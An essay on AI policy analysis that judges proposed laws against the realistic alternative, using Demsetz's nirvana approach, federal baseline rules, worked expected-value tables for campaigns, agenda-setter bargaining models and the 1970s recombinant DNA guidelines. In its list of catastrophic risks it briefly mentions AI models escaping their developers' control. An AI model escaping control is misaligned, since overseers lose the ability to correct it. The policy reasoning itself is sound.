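# Judging a proposed regulation against what would realistically happen without it

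## Three things a proposal can be compared with

Whether a proposed regulation would do good depends on what it is compared with, which policy analysts call the baseline. The baseline can be a world with no such regulation, an ideal law, or the laws that would probably pass if the proposal failed. Two people who expect the same effects from a bill can still disagree about it because they have different baselines in mind. For example, some people fear that the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause a catastrophe, and they want narrow laws to prevent one. But the legislatures that would have to pass those laws also pass many other AI laws, including some that these people consider bad. Without some idea of what would happen otherwise, it is hard to say whether promoting a narrow law in those legislatures does any good.

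A hypothetical bill, similar to ones that US states have considered, applies to companies that spend more than $100 million training a single AI model. Each company must publish a plan for testing whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, follow that plan, and tell a state office about any serious accident within three days. The maximum fine is $1 million. The bill provides for no inspectors and gives no official the power to stop a release.

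The bill is a modest improvement over having no law. Several large developers already publish such plans voluntarily, so their conduct would change little this year. But the bill would bind a company that has no plan, and it would make it harder for the others to drop theirs quietly when a competitor pulls ahead. Complying would mostly take staff time.

The bill is feeble compared with an ideal law, which would send independent inspectors into the companies, let a regulator block a dangerous release, and set fines that a large company would notice. The bill's $1 million fine is less than one per cent of what the company spent on training one model.

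If the bill fails, its sponsors might return next year with a version that adds inspectors, and with the votes to pass it. Passing the weak version now could then be a mistake, because a weak measure can lower support for a stronger one (an effect called crowding out). Or legislators who still want to be seen doing something about AI might turn to a bill that requires a licence for any software used to choose among job applicants or borrowers. That bill would do nothing about biological weapons and would cost thousands of small firms a good deal, so the weak bill might be worth fighting hard for if it would prevent that. Or Congress might be about to impose the same requirements nationwide, and then the state bill would make hardly any difference.

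The realistic alternative to a proposal is the range of outcomes that could follow without it, each weighted by its probability. This is broader than what political scientists call the reversion point, the policy that stays or takes effect if legislators reject a proposal, because it also includes what legislators do afterwards. Judging a proposal by the difference it makes to the realistic alternative is marginal reasoning, while judging it by whether regulation as a whole does good, or by whether the proposal meets an ideal, is all-or-nothing reasoning.

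### Narrow and broad AI laws

The licence for hiring software and the testing plan for weapons belong to different kinds of law, and much of the argument over AI policy depends on this difference.

In this debate, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a single event or chain of events kills or injures large numbers of people or does enormous damage. A 2025 California act on the most capable models sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. People worry most about models that give expert help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or escape their developer's control.

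A targeted law covers only risks of this size from the most capable models. It applies to frontier developers, the few companies that train those models, and legislators usually identify them by computing power, spending or revenue. Such a law typically requires a developer to publish a safety plan, test for dangerous abilities before release, report serious incidents, and leave employees free to warn the authorities. Stronger versions add outside audits or a power to block a release.

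Use-based regulation applies to particular uses of AI, such as hiring, lending or medical advice, regardless of the underlying model. The duties fall mainly on the firm that uses the system or sells it for that purpose. New York City, for example, requires employers to get an independent bias audit before using certain software to screen job applicants. Harms from these uses are usually smaller and more frequent than catastrophes, and a court can often compensate the victim. The damage from a catastrophe may exceed what the responsible company could pay, which is the main reason for wanting precautions in advance.

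The same firm can fall under both kinds of law, but a judgment about one does not carry over to the other. Someone may think hiring audits are a waste of money and safety plans for frontier developers are well worth the cost, or the reverse. The question "is AI regulation good?" is too broad to capture such views.

### Demsetz and the nirvana approach

Harold Demsetz made a similar argument about markets in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). He objected to economists concluding that a market was inefficient merely because it fell short of an ideal one, which he called the nirvana approach. His alternative, the comparative institution approach, is to ask which of the arrangements that could actually exist copes best with the problem. In a passage reproduced on the economics blog Conversable Economist, he allows the analyst to use an ideal as a yardstick, provided that the analyst compares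 every practical option with it and picks the one that falls least short.

Demsetz thought the nirvana approach was especially prone to three fallacies, and he found all three in a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had argued that free enterprise would invest too little in invention, and that the best result would need the government, or some other body outside the profit system, to pay for research. *The Nirvana Approach*, a sympathetic chapter from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank, explains Demsetz's reply.

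The "grass is always greener" fallacy is to infer from the faults of one arrangement that another must be better. Arrow examined free enterprise and found faults in it, but those faults don't show that government would do better. The chapter compares this to a figure-skating judge who watches only the first of two skaters and gives the prize to the second. Demsetz acknowledged that Arrow discussed some difficulties with government funding near the end of the paper, but they did not lead Arrow to revise his verdict on the market.

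The "free lunch" fallacy is treating a missing remedy as if it would cost nothing to supply. Inventors would take more risks if they could pass some of the risk to others, for instance through contracts under which a seller delivers goods only if a specified event occurs. Arrow observed that the real economy had no markets for such contracts and called the result non-optimal. Demsetz answered that the contracts cost something to set up and sell, so an economy wastes nothing by doing without them if the cost exceeds the gain. Similarly, mining is not inefficient just because miners leave some iron ore that would cost too much to extract.

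The "people could be different" fallacy is to blame an arrangement for ordinary human nature. Arrow's other reasons for expecting too little invention were that people dislike risk and that insured people take less care, which economists call moral hazard. Both are true and would remain so under any replacement. Demsetz pointed out that government employees dislike risk too, and that politicians fear losing office. According to him, that fear held back improvements to the postal service that might have led to layoffs.

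Admirers of the argument sometimes read too much into it. Demsetz only supposed that the missing contracts would cost more than they were worth, but the Fraser Institute's chapter concludes from their absence that the market had succeeded. The absence of a contract shows only that nobody found it worth offering. It doesn't show whether a public body could have spread the risk more cheaply, and by Demsetz's own principle, one cannot answer that by looking at the market alone.

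Demsetz himself had made a similar mistake two years earlier, in an article on property rights that explains why societies tend to move from shared to private ownership. He spent most of the article on the cost of getting people who share a resource to agree on rules for using it, and did not try to estimate the cost of converting the resource into private property. In *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, the law professor Daniel Cole calls this a perfect example of the nirvana approach. He adds that Demsetz's conclusion may still be right, but that the analysis is not enough to support it.

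The point applies to both government and market solutions. Cole quotes Ronald Coase, the economist who did most to found this way of thinking, as saying that the choice is always between arrangements "which are all more or less failures". The legal scholar Neil Komesar, whose work Cole is discussing, applied the lesson to a free-market proposal by Richard Epstein, who wanted courts to give landowners much broader protection against regulation. Komesar replied that this would take a judiciary so large that its basic character would change, and that most landowners might be better off with the failings of legislatures than with those of overloaded courts. Cole warns that without such comparisons policy goes in circles, as a market failure leads to a government remedy, the remedy fails, and people call for the market again.

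In AI policy, the argument applies to advocates who say developers need a regulator because they are racing one another, but who don't ask what that regulator would know or whom it would listen to. It also applies to opponents who compare a bill with a market in which careless developers pay for all the harm they do, since no company can pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets. And it applies to critics who want a bill to fail because it has loopholes, when no version without loopholes is on offer. Critics who fault the invented bill for lacking inspectors forget that inspectors need salaries and that including them would very likely lose votes. Those who hold out for the law that would pass without lobbying assume that people would behave differently than they do.

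However, unlike the cost of digging up ore, what a legislature will pass depends partly on what campaigners ask for. An advocate who always settles for what looks available may help keep the options limited. Ideal laws therefore have a use beyond serving as Demsetz's yardstick, because asking for one can change what the legislature will pass, though whether it does in a given case is a matter of evidence.

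### The official baseline

US federal agencies have to make this kind of comparison in writing. Before they issue an important rule, they estimate its costs and benefits under Circular A-4, guidance that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued in 2003. The Biden administration replaced the circular in November 2023. President Trump's January 2025 executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), directed OMB to revoke the new version and bring back the old one, so the 2003 text is again in force. The economist Joseph Cordes was one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026), he focused mainly on other parts of it, such as the rate at which agencies discount future benefits and whether a dollar should count for more when it goes to a poorer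 person.

Under the 2003 circular, an agency's baseline is its best estimate of how the world would look without the proposed action, which may differ from how it looks today. In guidance to its own analysts, the Environmental Protection Agency says that a "no action" baseline assumes no change in the regulatory programme, which "does not necessarily mean that no change in current conditions will take place" (EPA 2017). Analysts should allow for changes in population, technology, economic activity and consumer tastes, for how far industry complies with the rules, and for what other government bodies require.

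The choice of baseline can make a large difference to a law's estimated effect. Suppose ten companies train frontier models, four of them now publish safety plans, and a proposed law would make all ten do so. Compared with today, the law adds six plans. But if three more companies would have published plans within two years anyway, under pressure from customers or insurers, the law adds only three. If competition would instead have driven three of the present four to abandon their plans, the law accounts for nine. Where more than one baseline is reasonable and the choice would significantly change the result, the circular advises agencies to consider measuring against each.

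Agencies have often done this poorly. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, scored agencies' analyses from 2008 to 2010 on how well they described the world without the rule, now and in the future. The average was 2.4 out of 5. Of 72 rules, four scored zero because the analysis had no clear baseline, and another 15 scored one because the agency asserted a baseline without evidence. These scores are graders' judgements from an organisation generally sceptical of regulation, and they are more than a decade old, but over a quarter of the analyses had the basic fault of lacking a baseline backed by evidence.

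Circular A-4 governs agencies. A legislator or campaign group judging a bill also has to consider what the legislature will do next if the bill fails, which an agency can mostly leave out.

### Whole classes and single additions

People often answer a question about one bill with a verdict on regulation in general. The general question is legitimate, and Congress has required official answers to it. OMB (2004), a report under the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, estimated the total costs and benefits of major federal rules that the office had reviewed over the previous ten years. However, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Ten Thousand Commandments* (2026), a survey of federal regulation from a group that campaigns to reduce it, argues that nobody agrees on the costs and benefits of regulation, for single rules or in total, and that nobody ever will, because an outsider cannot calculate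 the opportunities that people gave up.

Even if that is right about the totals, it does less damage to a comparison between two futures, because anything that is the same in both doesn't affect the result. Someone choosing between the invented AI bill and its realistic alternative doesn't need to know what the clean-air rules have cost. A verdict on a whole class of rules also doesn't settle whether to add another. The next food-labelling rule may waste money even if food-safety law has saved a great many lives. Likewise, someone who thinks federal regulation has done more harm than good can consistently support one more rule.

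The record of a class of laws is evidence about a new law in that class. If agencies have tended to stretch narrow mandates, or if small reporting duties have tended to grow into licensing schemes, a new narrow law will probably go the same way, and that belongs in the estimate of its effects. Choosing the right class is difficult. The history of bias audits for hiring software has little bearing on whether six or seven very large companies will honestly test their models for help with weapons, but the history of safety reporting in aviation or nuclear power might be more relevant.

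### Supporting a bill and campaigning for one

Shortly before a vote, a bill's text is mostly settled and legislators have already heard about the problem. The remaining decision is whether to pass the bill, so the baseline is what would happen if it failed.

A campaign begins much earlier, before there is a bill, and its baseline is what the legislature would do without the campaign. The campaign can change which bills members introduce, who drafts them and how frightened the public is. It may make worse laws less likely by giving legislators who want to act on AI something sensible to vote for (displacement). Or it may make bad laws more likely, because the alarm it spreads about catastrophes helps other sponsors pass them on different subjects (feeding). Campaigners also have little control over what becomes of their draft once committees and lobbyists amend it.

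Whether a campaign was worth starting and whether its bill is worth supporting are separate judgements. A legislator may think the campaign was a mistake and still vote for the bill, since defeating it would not undo the alarm the campaign caused and might lead to something worse. A campaigner may have been right to start the campaign and also right to oppose the bill that came out of committee two years later. The resources involved also differ, since a letter of support takes an afternoon, while a campaign takes years of work and money that could have gone to something else.

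## How to calculate the difference a proposal makes

People who are considering a campaign for a targeted law can put its realistic alternative into numbers. They list the ways the legislature's work on AI might end, give each outcome a value, and estimate its probability twice, without the campaign and with it. Then:

value of the campaign = Σ (probability with the campaign − probability without it) × value of the outcome

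The Σ means that they add up the products for all the outcomes. They can measure value in lives, dollars or any other unit that allows a comparison, and they subtract the cost of the campaign from the total at the end. They can set the value of any outcome to zero. The probabilities add up to 100 per cent in both futures, so adding the same amount to every outcome's value doesn't change the answer.

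### A worked example

Suppose that in one session a legislature can pass no AI law (scored 0), a bad broad law such as one requiring a licence for all hiring software (−10), a targeted law (+6), or both laws (−4). The invented probabilities below cover a session without a campaign for the targeted law and two ways a campaign might turn out.

| Outcome | Value | No campaign | Campaign with displacement | Campaign with feeding |
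|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Bad broad law only | −10 | 40% | 25% | 45% |
| Targeted law only | +6 | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| Both laws | −4 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Expected value | | −3.9 | −1.4 | −4.4 |

Without a campaign, the broad law passing alone contributes −4.0, the targeted law alone +0.3, and both laws together −0.2, for an expected value of −3.9. If the campaign's bill draws support away from the broad law (displacement), the expected value rises to −1.4, an improvement of 2.5. If the campaign's warnings win votes for the broad law too (feeding), the expected value falls to −4.4, so the campaign does 0.5 of harm.

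Under displacement, campaigning for the targeted bill produces a gain of 2.5, even though the expected value of the legislature's work is still negative. People would lose that gain if they followed the common argument that they should stay out because AI regulation does more harm than good overall. Under feeding, the campaign makes things worse, even though the targeted law is 16 better than the broad law and 6 better than no law. The targeted bill's advantage over the broad one is therefore not enough to justify campaigning for it, though people often argue that it is.

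Versions of both arguments appeared in an April 2024 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argued that governments care little about costs that fall abroad or after the next election and a lot about small, well-organised groups, so more government involvement would probably make the worst risks of AI worse. A commenter called Mjreard replied that Tabarrok had failed to think on the margin. Mjreard argued that the people who got Germany to invest in solar research in the early 2000s did a lot of good, even if energy policy as a whole went badly, and didn't have to support restrictions on nuclear power to do it. Their choice was between bad energy policy with solar research and the same policy without it.

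Mjreard's answer works if the bad policies are coming anyway and the campaign doesn't make them more likely. Tabarrok agreed that the point about narrow advocacy was fair but doubted that its effects stay narrow. He said most of it relies on fear of AI, which other people can use. His example was a Senate hearing in May 2023 where Senator Blumenthal read out a sentence by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. This is a small example of advocacy about one risk feeding concern about another, though Blumenthal's remark was not a vote for a policy. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, a post on a related forum, raises the further concern that talk of a dangerous technology may encourage governments to race for it.

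Tabarrok gave another example, the National Environmental Policy Act. He argued that environmentalists got the law they asked for, and it now holds up solar and wind farms while exempting much oil and gas. Unlike the objection about fear, this one concerns the value of the targeted law itself, which might start at +6 and turn negative as other interests learn to use it. It would apply even if the campaign for the law had no side effects. A commenter, tlevin, replied that one bad case isn't enough, since the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol belong to the same class. To predict failure for AI law, Tabarrok would have to show that cases like the environmental act are more numerous or more relevant than the successes.

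### The break-even condition

In the example, having both laws is worth exactly the sum of having each, since 6 − 10 = −4. That allows a shortcut. Let T be the probability that the targeted law passes, alone or alongside the broad one, and let B be the same for the broad law. The expected value is then 6T − 10B, and the value of a campaign is

6 × (change in T) − 10 × (change in B)

Both campaigns in the table raise T from 10 to 35 per cent, which adds 1.5. They differ only in their effect on B. Displacement lowers B from 45 to 35 per cent, which adds 1.0, and feeding raises it from 45 to 65 per cent, which subtracts 2.0. A campaign that raises T by 25 points breaks even if it raises B by 15 points, because 10 × 15 equals 6 × 25.

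In general, a campaign that makes the targeted law more likely does good as long as

(rise in B) ÷ (rise in T) < (benefit of the targeted law) ÷ (harm of the broad law)

Here the ratio on the right is 0.6. If the broad law did three times as much harm, the ratio would be 0.2, and the campaign would do more harm than good if it raised B by more than 5 points. A campaign that alarms the legislature without making its own bill any more likely does harm with no benefit to offset it.

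Campaigners usually don't know in advance which column applies. If q is the probability of displacement, the campaign's expected value is 2.5q − 0.5(1 − q), which is positive when q is more than one in six. If the broad law is worth −20, the same shifts in probability give a gain of 3.5 or a loss of 2.5, and q has to be above about 42 per cent. Campaigners who think the likely bad laws would be merely wasteful can therefore act on fairly weak evidence of displacement, but they need much better evidence if they think those laws would be ruinous.

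The shortcut fails when one law changes the effect of the other. A targeted federal law might preempt the worst parts of a broad state law. If having both laws were worth 0 instead of −4, the feeding campaign would do 0.1 of good. But complying with two overlapping sets of duties might cost companies more than the total cost of complying with each set alone, and then the campaign would do more harm than the table shows.

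The calculation is simpler for a legislator who votes after the campaign is over. Passing the targeted law is worth 6 whether or not the broad law also passes. The legislator should vote for it unless its passage would make the broad law at least 60 percentage points more likely.

### Where the numbers come from

Giving What We Can's *Political change* notes that donors to advocacy groups need to estimate the value of success and how much a donation makes success more likely. Both are hard to estimate, and the second is usually harder. Giving Green, which assesses climate charities, applied the formula in *Activism* (2021). Its analysts estimated how much carbon dioxide a bipartisan climate bill and a more progressive, party-line bill would each avert between 2022 and 2030. They multiplied each estimate by an assumed change in the bill's probability due to activism, then compared the result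 with the cost. They judged there was a low risk that activism would make the bipartisan bill less likely, which would have made the result negative if that bill were also very effective. Because the changes in probability were assumptions, the conclusion depends on how well the analysts judged Congress.

The probability can be built up from smaller estimates. *Writing your representatives*, a forum post about letters to legislators, multiplies the shift in a legislator's vote per message by the number of legislators, and then by the chance that each one per cent shift in the vote changes the outcome. This is a reasonable way to estimate the change in T, but it leaves out the change in B, which may occur because a legislator who reads a letter supporting one bill may also conclude that voters are frightened of AI.

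Campaigners also need to know whether someone else would have got the same policy passed without them. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff (posting as zdgroff, 2023), follows more than 800 policies that US states put to close referendums after 1900. A century later, just under 80 per cent of those that barely passed were in force, against just under 40 per cent of those that barely failed, so winning a close vote raised the chance that a policy was in force by about 40 percentage points. Launching a successful campaign raised it by about 60 points, on the fairly strong assumption that a repeat attempt has the same effect as a first one. Launching has a larger effect partly because a policy that nobody has proposed lacks the supporters who may try again when a ballot measure loses. By the same reasoning, a campaign for a targeted AI law adds less if several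 other groups would have drafted one.

### Who gains when the alternative looks bad

The table treats the two laws as fixed, but in practice someone writes each bill, and what that person can get passed depends on what happens if the bill fails. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) introduced the standard model of this. An agenda setter makes one take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and if voters reject it, the reversion point takes effect. The typical setter in the paper was a school superintendent who wanted the largest budget voters would approve, perhaps because they sincerely believed the money did good.

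Suppose policies lie on a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher number means a larger budget or a stricter law. A voter's ideal is 4, and the voter dislikes a policy more the further it is from 4 in either direction. If the reversion point is 0, the voter will accept anything up to 8, because 0 and 8 are equally far from 4. A setter who wants as much as possible therefore proposes 8. If the reversion point is 3, the voter accepts nothing above 5. The limit is twice the ideal minus the reversion point. If the reversion point is 4 or higher, the setter can't get any increase. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026), a paper on bargaining in which one side may be unable to evaluate the proposals, divides the scale the same way for a reversion point of 0. A policy below twice the voter's ideal makes both sides better off, and one above it benefits only the setter.

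Romer and Rosenthal summed up the general lesson as "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat". Their example was a highway department that must knock down an old bridge to build a new one. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the replacement that voters will approve, although the best size for a new bridge has nothing to do with the state of the old one. They also doubted a popular plan to make federal programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but a fallback of no funding would help any agency whose work Congress couldn't bear to lose.

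School budgets in Oregon let researchers test this. Voters there had to approve spending above a legal limit based on the district's 1916 spending, so the fallback varied widely for reasons that had little to do with current needs, and in some districts it was zero. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) reports results that support the model and describes earlier work that found the threat strongest where the fallback was too low to keep schools open. In 1987 Oregon raised the fallback to at least the previous year's spending. *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal) found that this "sharply limited" the setters' power to win approval for relatively large budgets. A change in the rules is better evidence than a comparison between districts, since rich and poor districts may differ in many ways.

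Voters' beliefs about the fallback matter too. Many Oregon voters didn't know how much state aid their schools would receive in any case, so they thought the fallback was worse than it was. Ladha and colleagues found that this led to important increases in spending. Anyone who can make the alternative look bad can therefore extract more. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) studies a setter who can also choose what evidence to show the person with the veto. This helps the setter when the two are likely to want quite different things, and the best strategy is then to reveal only part of the truth.

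The model can illustrate how feeding and displacement could work in an AI debate. Suppose a legislator with an ideal of 4 thinks that having no AI law is about as good as a law at 3, and so accepts nothing above 5. Feeding happens if a campaign persuades the legislator that having no law is as bad as a law at 0. The limit then rises to 8, and the campaign doesn't get to choose who proposes a law at 8. Displacement happens if the campaign also puts forward a sensible targeted bill at 3 with a good chance of passing. The fallback for anyone voting on the broad bill then returns to 3, and the limit returns to 5. The same campaign can do both, but warnings tend to spread further than draft bills.

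The model fits legislatures less well than school boards. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that one agenda setter controls all proposals, but many members of a legislature can introduce bills. They also left out vote-trading and coalitions. Laws on hiring software and on biological weapons differ in kind, so a single scale of strictness doesn't capture the difference. I would trust the model more for the direction of an effect than for its size.

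### Reasons to refuse an improvement

If there will be only one offer, anyone who prefers it to what would happen without it should accept. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, therefore finds it puzzling that people who fear AI catastrophes oppose bills that would reduce the risk a little. There are sound reasons to refuse in some circumstances, but each has a reply.

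Bargainers who will meet again may need a reputation for refusing unfair deals. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers two players who can predict each other's strategies. Each gets 12 if they cooperate throughout and 8 if they never cooperate. One player proposes a deal that would give himself 14 and the other 9. Accepting 9 looks better than getting 8, but a player known to accept such deals will never be offered 12. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also ends up worse off than under the fair one. Tom Shlomi gives an example with money. If a fair trade pays $10 each and someone offers you $4 while keeping $15, you accept slightly less than two-thirds of the time. The other side then expects slightly less than $10, so they would have done better to offer the fair trade.

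The assumption that the other side can predict your strategy and will bargain with you again is weak for legislation, because legislators retire and lose elections. Campaign groups can't bind one another, so if one holds out for a better bill, another may endorse the weak one and get the credit. Yudkowsky's rule also takes the fair outcome as given (he calls the definition "magical"), but a sponsor who gave up the inspectors to win over a committee may sincerely believe the result is generous. The people who bear the risk while the groups build their reputation are mostly not part of the negotiations.

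Rejecting a proposal may lead to a better one. When President Obama vetoed a bill, his message said that he would sign a version that dealt with his objections. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) analyses this kind of bargaining, in which the proposer doesn't know exactly what the veto player wants and can keep making offers. If both sides are patient, one possible outcome is that the proposer starts high and retreats so quickly that most veto players get nearly what they want. In that case, it makes sense to reject early offers even when they are better than the fallback.

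However, they found that the proposer can sometimes turn this around with a tactic called leapfrogging. On the 0-to-10 scale, the proposer wants 10, and the veto player's ideal is either 4 or 7, but the proposer doesn't know which. The proposer first offers just under 4. A veto player whose ideal is 4 accepts. One whose ideal is 7 refuses, hoping for 7, but the refusal reveals the ideal, and the proposer then offers 10 and sticks to it. The veto player accepts because 10 is closer to 7 than 0 is. With these numbers, the tactic benefits the proposer when the proposer thinks an ideal of 7 is more than twice as likely as an ideal of 4.

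Whether it makes sense to reject a proposal also depends on whether there will be another vote. Of the 111 Oregon districts that Ladha and colleagues studied for 1971, 69 passed a budget at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. Voters who said no could expect another vote within the year, and the theory predicts that each new proposal will be smaller than the last. Even so, some districts' schools closed for months in the meantime. When a legislature rejects an AI bill, there is no guarantee of a second vote.

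Further rounds do not always help those who refuse, either. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example with four policies, A, B, C and D. The agenda setter likes A best, then B, C and D, and D is the current policy. One voter ranks them D, A, B, C, another B, C, D, A, and a third C, D, A, B. There are three rounds of voting, and the winner of each becomes the fallback for the next. The setter proposes C, then B, then A, and wins every time. All three voters prefer D to A, yet they end up with A, because they can see that rejecting C in the first round would lead to B, and two of the three prefer A to B. In the paper's general result, the setter is stronger when there is a deadline and when favours or unrelated issues can be added to a bill, and much weaker when the process is open-ended. Holding out is therefore least promising at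 the end of a session, against a bill tied to something else that members want.

A weak law that is hard to amend may stay in force for decades and keep a stronger one out. In that case, refusing the weak law may be the only way to get the stronger one. The referendum study by zdgroff gives this some support. Policies that narrowly passed mostly stayed in place, and the most likely explanation was that people stopped paying attention to the subject after the vote. There were only slight signs that passing a policy led to similar policies or to a backlash.

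But inattention also helps keep defeated proposals from returning. More than 60 per cent of the policies that narrowly failed were still not in force a century later. In Congress, failed proposals often came back in a weaker form. Defeated local measures to conserve land recover somewhat better. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found that places where such a referendum barely failed went on to pass about 0.28 more of them than places where it barely passed. They conclude that defeat is often reversed, though an average of 0.28 means that most defeats were not offset by a later win. For AI, *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* describes the marginal benefit of weak rules as small, so a modest amount of crowding out could cancel it.

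### The price of delay

Suppose the choice is between taking a weak bill now, worth 0.6 a year, and waiting for a strong one, worth 1.0 a year, and that only the next ten years count. Passing the weak bill now is worth 6. If the strong bill would take two more years, it is worth 8. The value of waiting also depends on p, the probability of getting the strong bill after refusing the weak one.

If refusing leads either to the strong bill or to nothing, refusing is better when 8p is more than 6, so p, the chance that the strong bill passes, must be above 75 per cent. If the weak bill has an even chance of passing two years late whenever the strong one fails, that chance is worth 2.4, and p need only exceed 64 per cent. But if the legislature passes the weak bill now, it might strengthen it later. A 25 per cent chance of that after two years adds 0.8 to the value of accepting and raises the threshold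 to 79 per cent. If defeating the weak bill also makes the bad broad law 10 points more likely, that subtracts 10 × 0.1 = 1 from the value of refusing and raises the threshold to 96 per cent, and hardly anyone can be that sure about a legislature.

Apart from the reputation argument, the case for waiting depends on crowding out. Passing the weak bill must make the strong one less likely, by enough to outweigh the benefits lost during the wait. If passing the weak bill had no effect on the chance of getting the strong one two years later, accepting it would always be better, by at least the 1.2 that it is worth over those two years.

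The length of the wait and the number of years counted can matter as much as the probability. If the strong bill would take four years instead of two, it is worth at best 6, the same as the weak bill now, so waiting for it can't produce a better result. If the next fifty years count instead of ten, a two-year wait matters less, and in the simplest version of the calculation the threshold falls from 75 to 62.5 per cent. But zdgroff warned that a policy can stop mattering while it is still on the books, for example because AI transforms everything, so the fact that policies last a long time may not justify counting fifty years. People who expect such AI within a decade are often the most tempted to hold out for a strong law, but on this arithmetic waiting is hardest for them to justify.

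## Genetic engineering in the 1970s: scientists' own rules and the bills in Congress

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to cut DNA, the molecule that carries genes, and join pieces from different organisms into what they called recombinant DNA. Some feared it might be dangerous, so they asked their colleagues to pause and then wrote safety rules for their own laboratories. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to put those rules, or stricter ones, into law, and none passed. The people involved often said what they expected to happen if a measure failed, so their forecasts can be compared with what happened.

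### From a pause to an agreement

The worry began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing in 1971. Berg wanted to join genes from a monkey virus, which caused tumours in hamsters, to bacterial genes, then put the hybrid into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the E. coli step. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs these events from archives and interviews. Donald Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, in 1975.

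In July 1974 Berg and colleagues published a letter on behalf of the National Academy of Sciences. They asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They also urged caution with other animal DNA, asked NIH to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

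About 150 scientists and 16 journalists came to that meeting, held in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg chose whom to invite. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist, objected to one group's detailed proposals because they might end up "crystallizing into legislation". The lawyers at the meeting thought that some government control was coming anyway. One of them alarmed the audience by suggesting that the secretary of labor might have final authority over laboratory rules. According to Fredrickson, the lawyers' forecasts strengthened the scientists' resolve to agree on something themselves. On the last morning they voted to resume work with safeguards. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including Lederberg and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter.

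### What the guidelines required

The new NIH advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the next day and spent most of the year expanding it into guidelines, which NIH issued on 23 June 1976. The guidelines followed a principle agreed at Asilomar, which *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarises as matching containment to the estimated risk.

Physical containment had four levels, from P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory needed little beyond ordinary good practice, while a P4 laboratory needed airlocks, protective clothing and air pressure low enough to keep organisms from drifting out. Researchers also had to use biological containment, meaning weakened strains of E. coli with little chance of surviving outside the laboratory (Environmental Law Reporter, 1977). The guidelines banned some experiments, including certain work with toxin genes and drug resistance.

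The guidelines applied only to researchers with NIH money, and the main penalty for breaking them was losing that money. Other federal agencies soon applied the guidelines to the research they funded. Companies did not have to comply, but most chose to, according to Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*.

Federal law required a statement of environmental effects before a major action, and preparing one could take years. Fredrickson released the guidelines without waiting for the statement. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he explains that scientists were starting to drift away from the Asilomar agreement, and that critics in several towns were threatening to seek local rules or bans if federal standards did not come soon. He was comparing the guidelines with what he thought would happen if he waited.

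The rules also made some research harder. Researchers who wanted to clone the human insulin gene needed a P4 laboratory, and these were scarce. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how Herbert Boyer, a founder of the company Genentech, avoided this requirement by having chemists build an artificial gene, which did not fall under the strictest rules.

### Cambridge and the states

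On the day NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard University's plan for a special laboratory for this research. Two weeks later, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. Science for the People was an organisation of scientists and activists who wanted public control of research. Berg and Watson had written to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, because they feared a complete ban, according to the historical study *A Controversy On Tape*.

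The Cambridge City Council also appointed a review board of nine residents, who questioned experts for five months and recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions. The council made these recommendations law in February 1977. The law required institutions, for example, to prepare a manual of all their procedures. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Vellucci proposed a total ban at the meeting where the law passed, and lost.

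Other places considered stricter measures. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it in the summer of 1977 after what Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) calls furious lobbying by biologists. In California, Governor Jerry Brown supported drafting a law that would have been much tougher than the guidelines, according to *One city’s concern* (1977), an article in the New Zealand newspaper the Press.

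### The bills of 1977 and 1978

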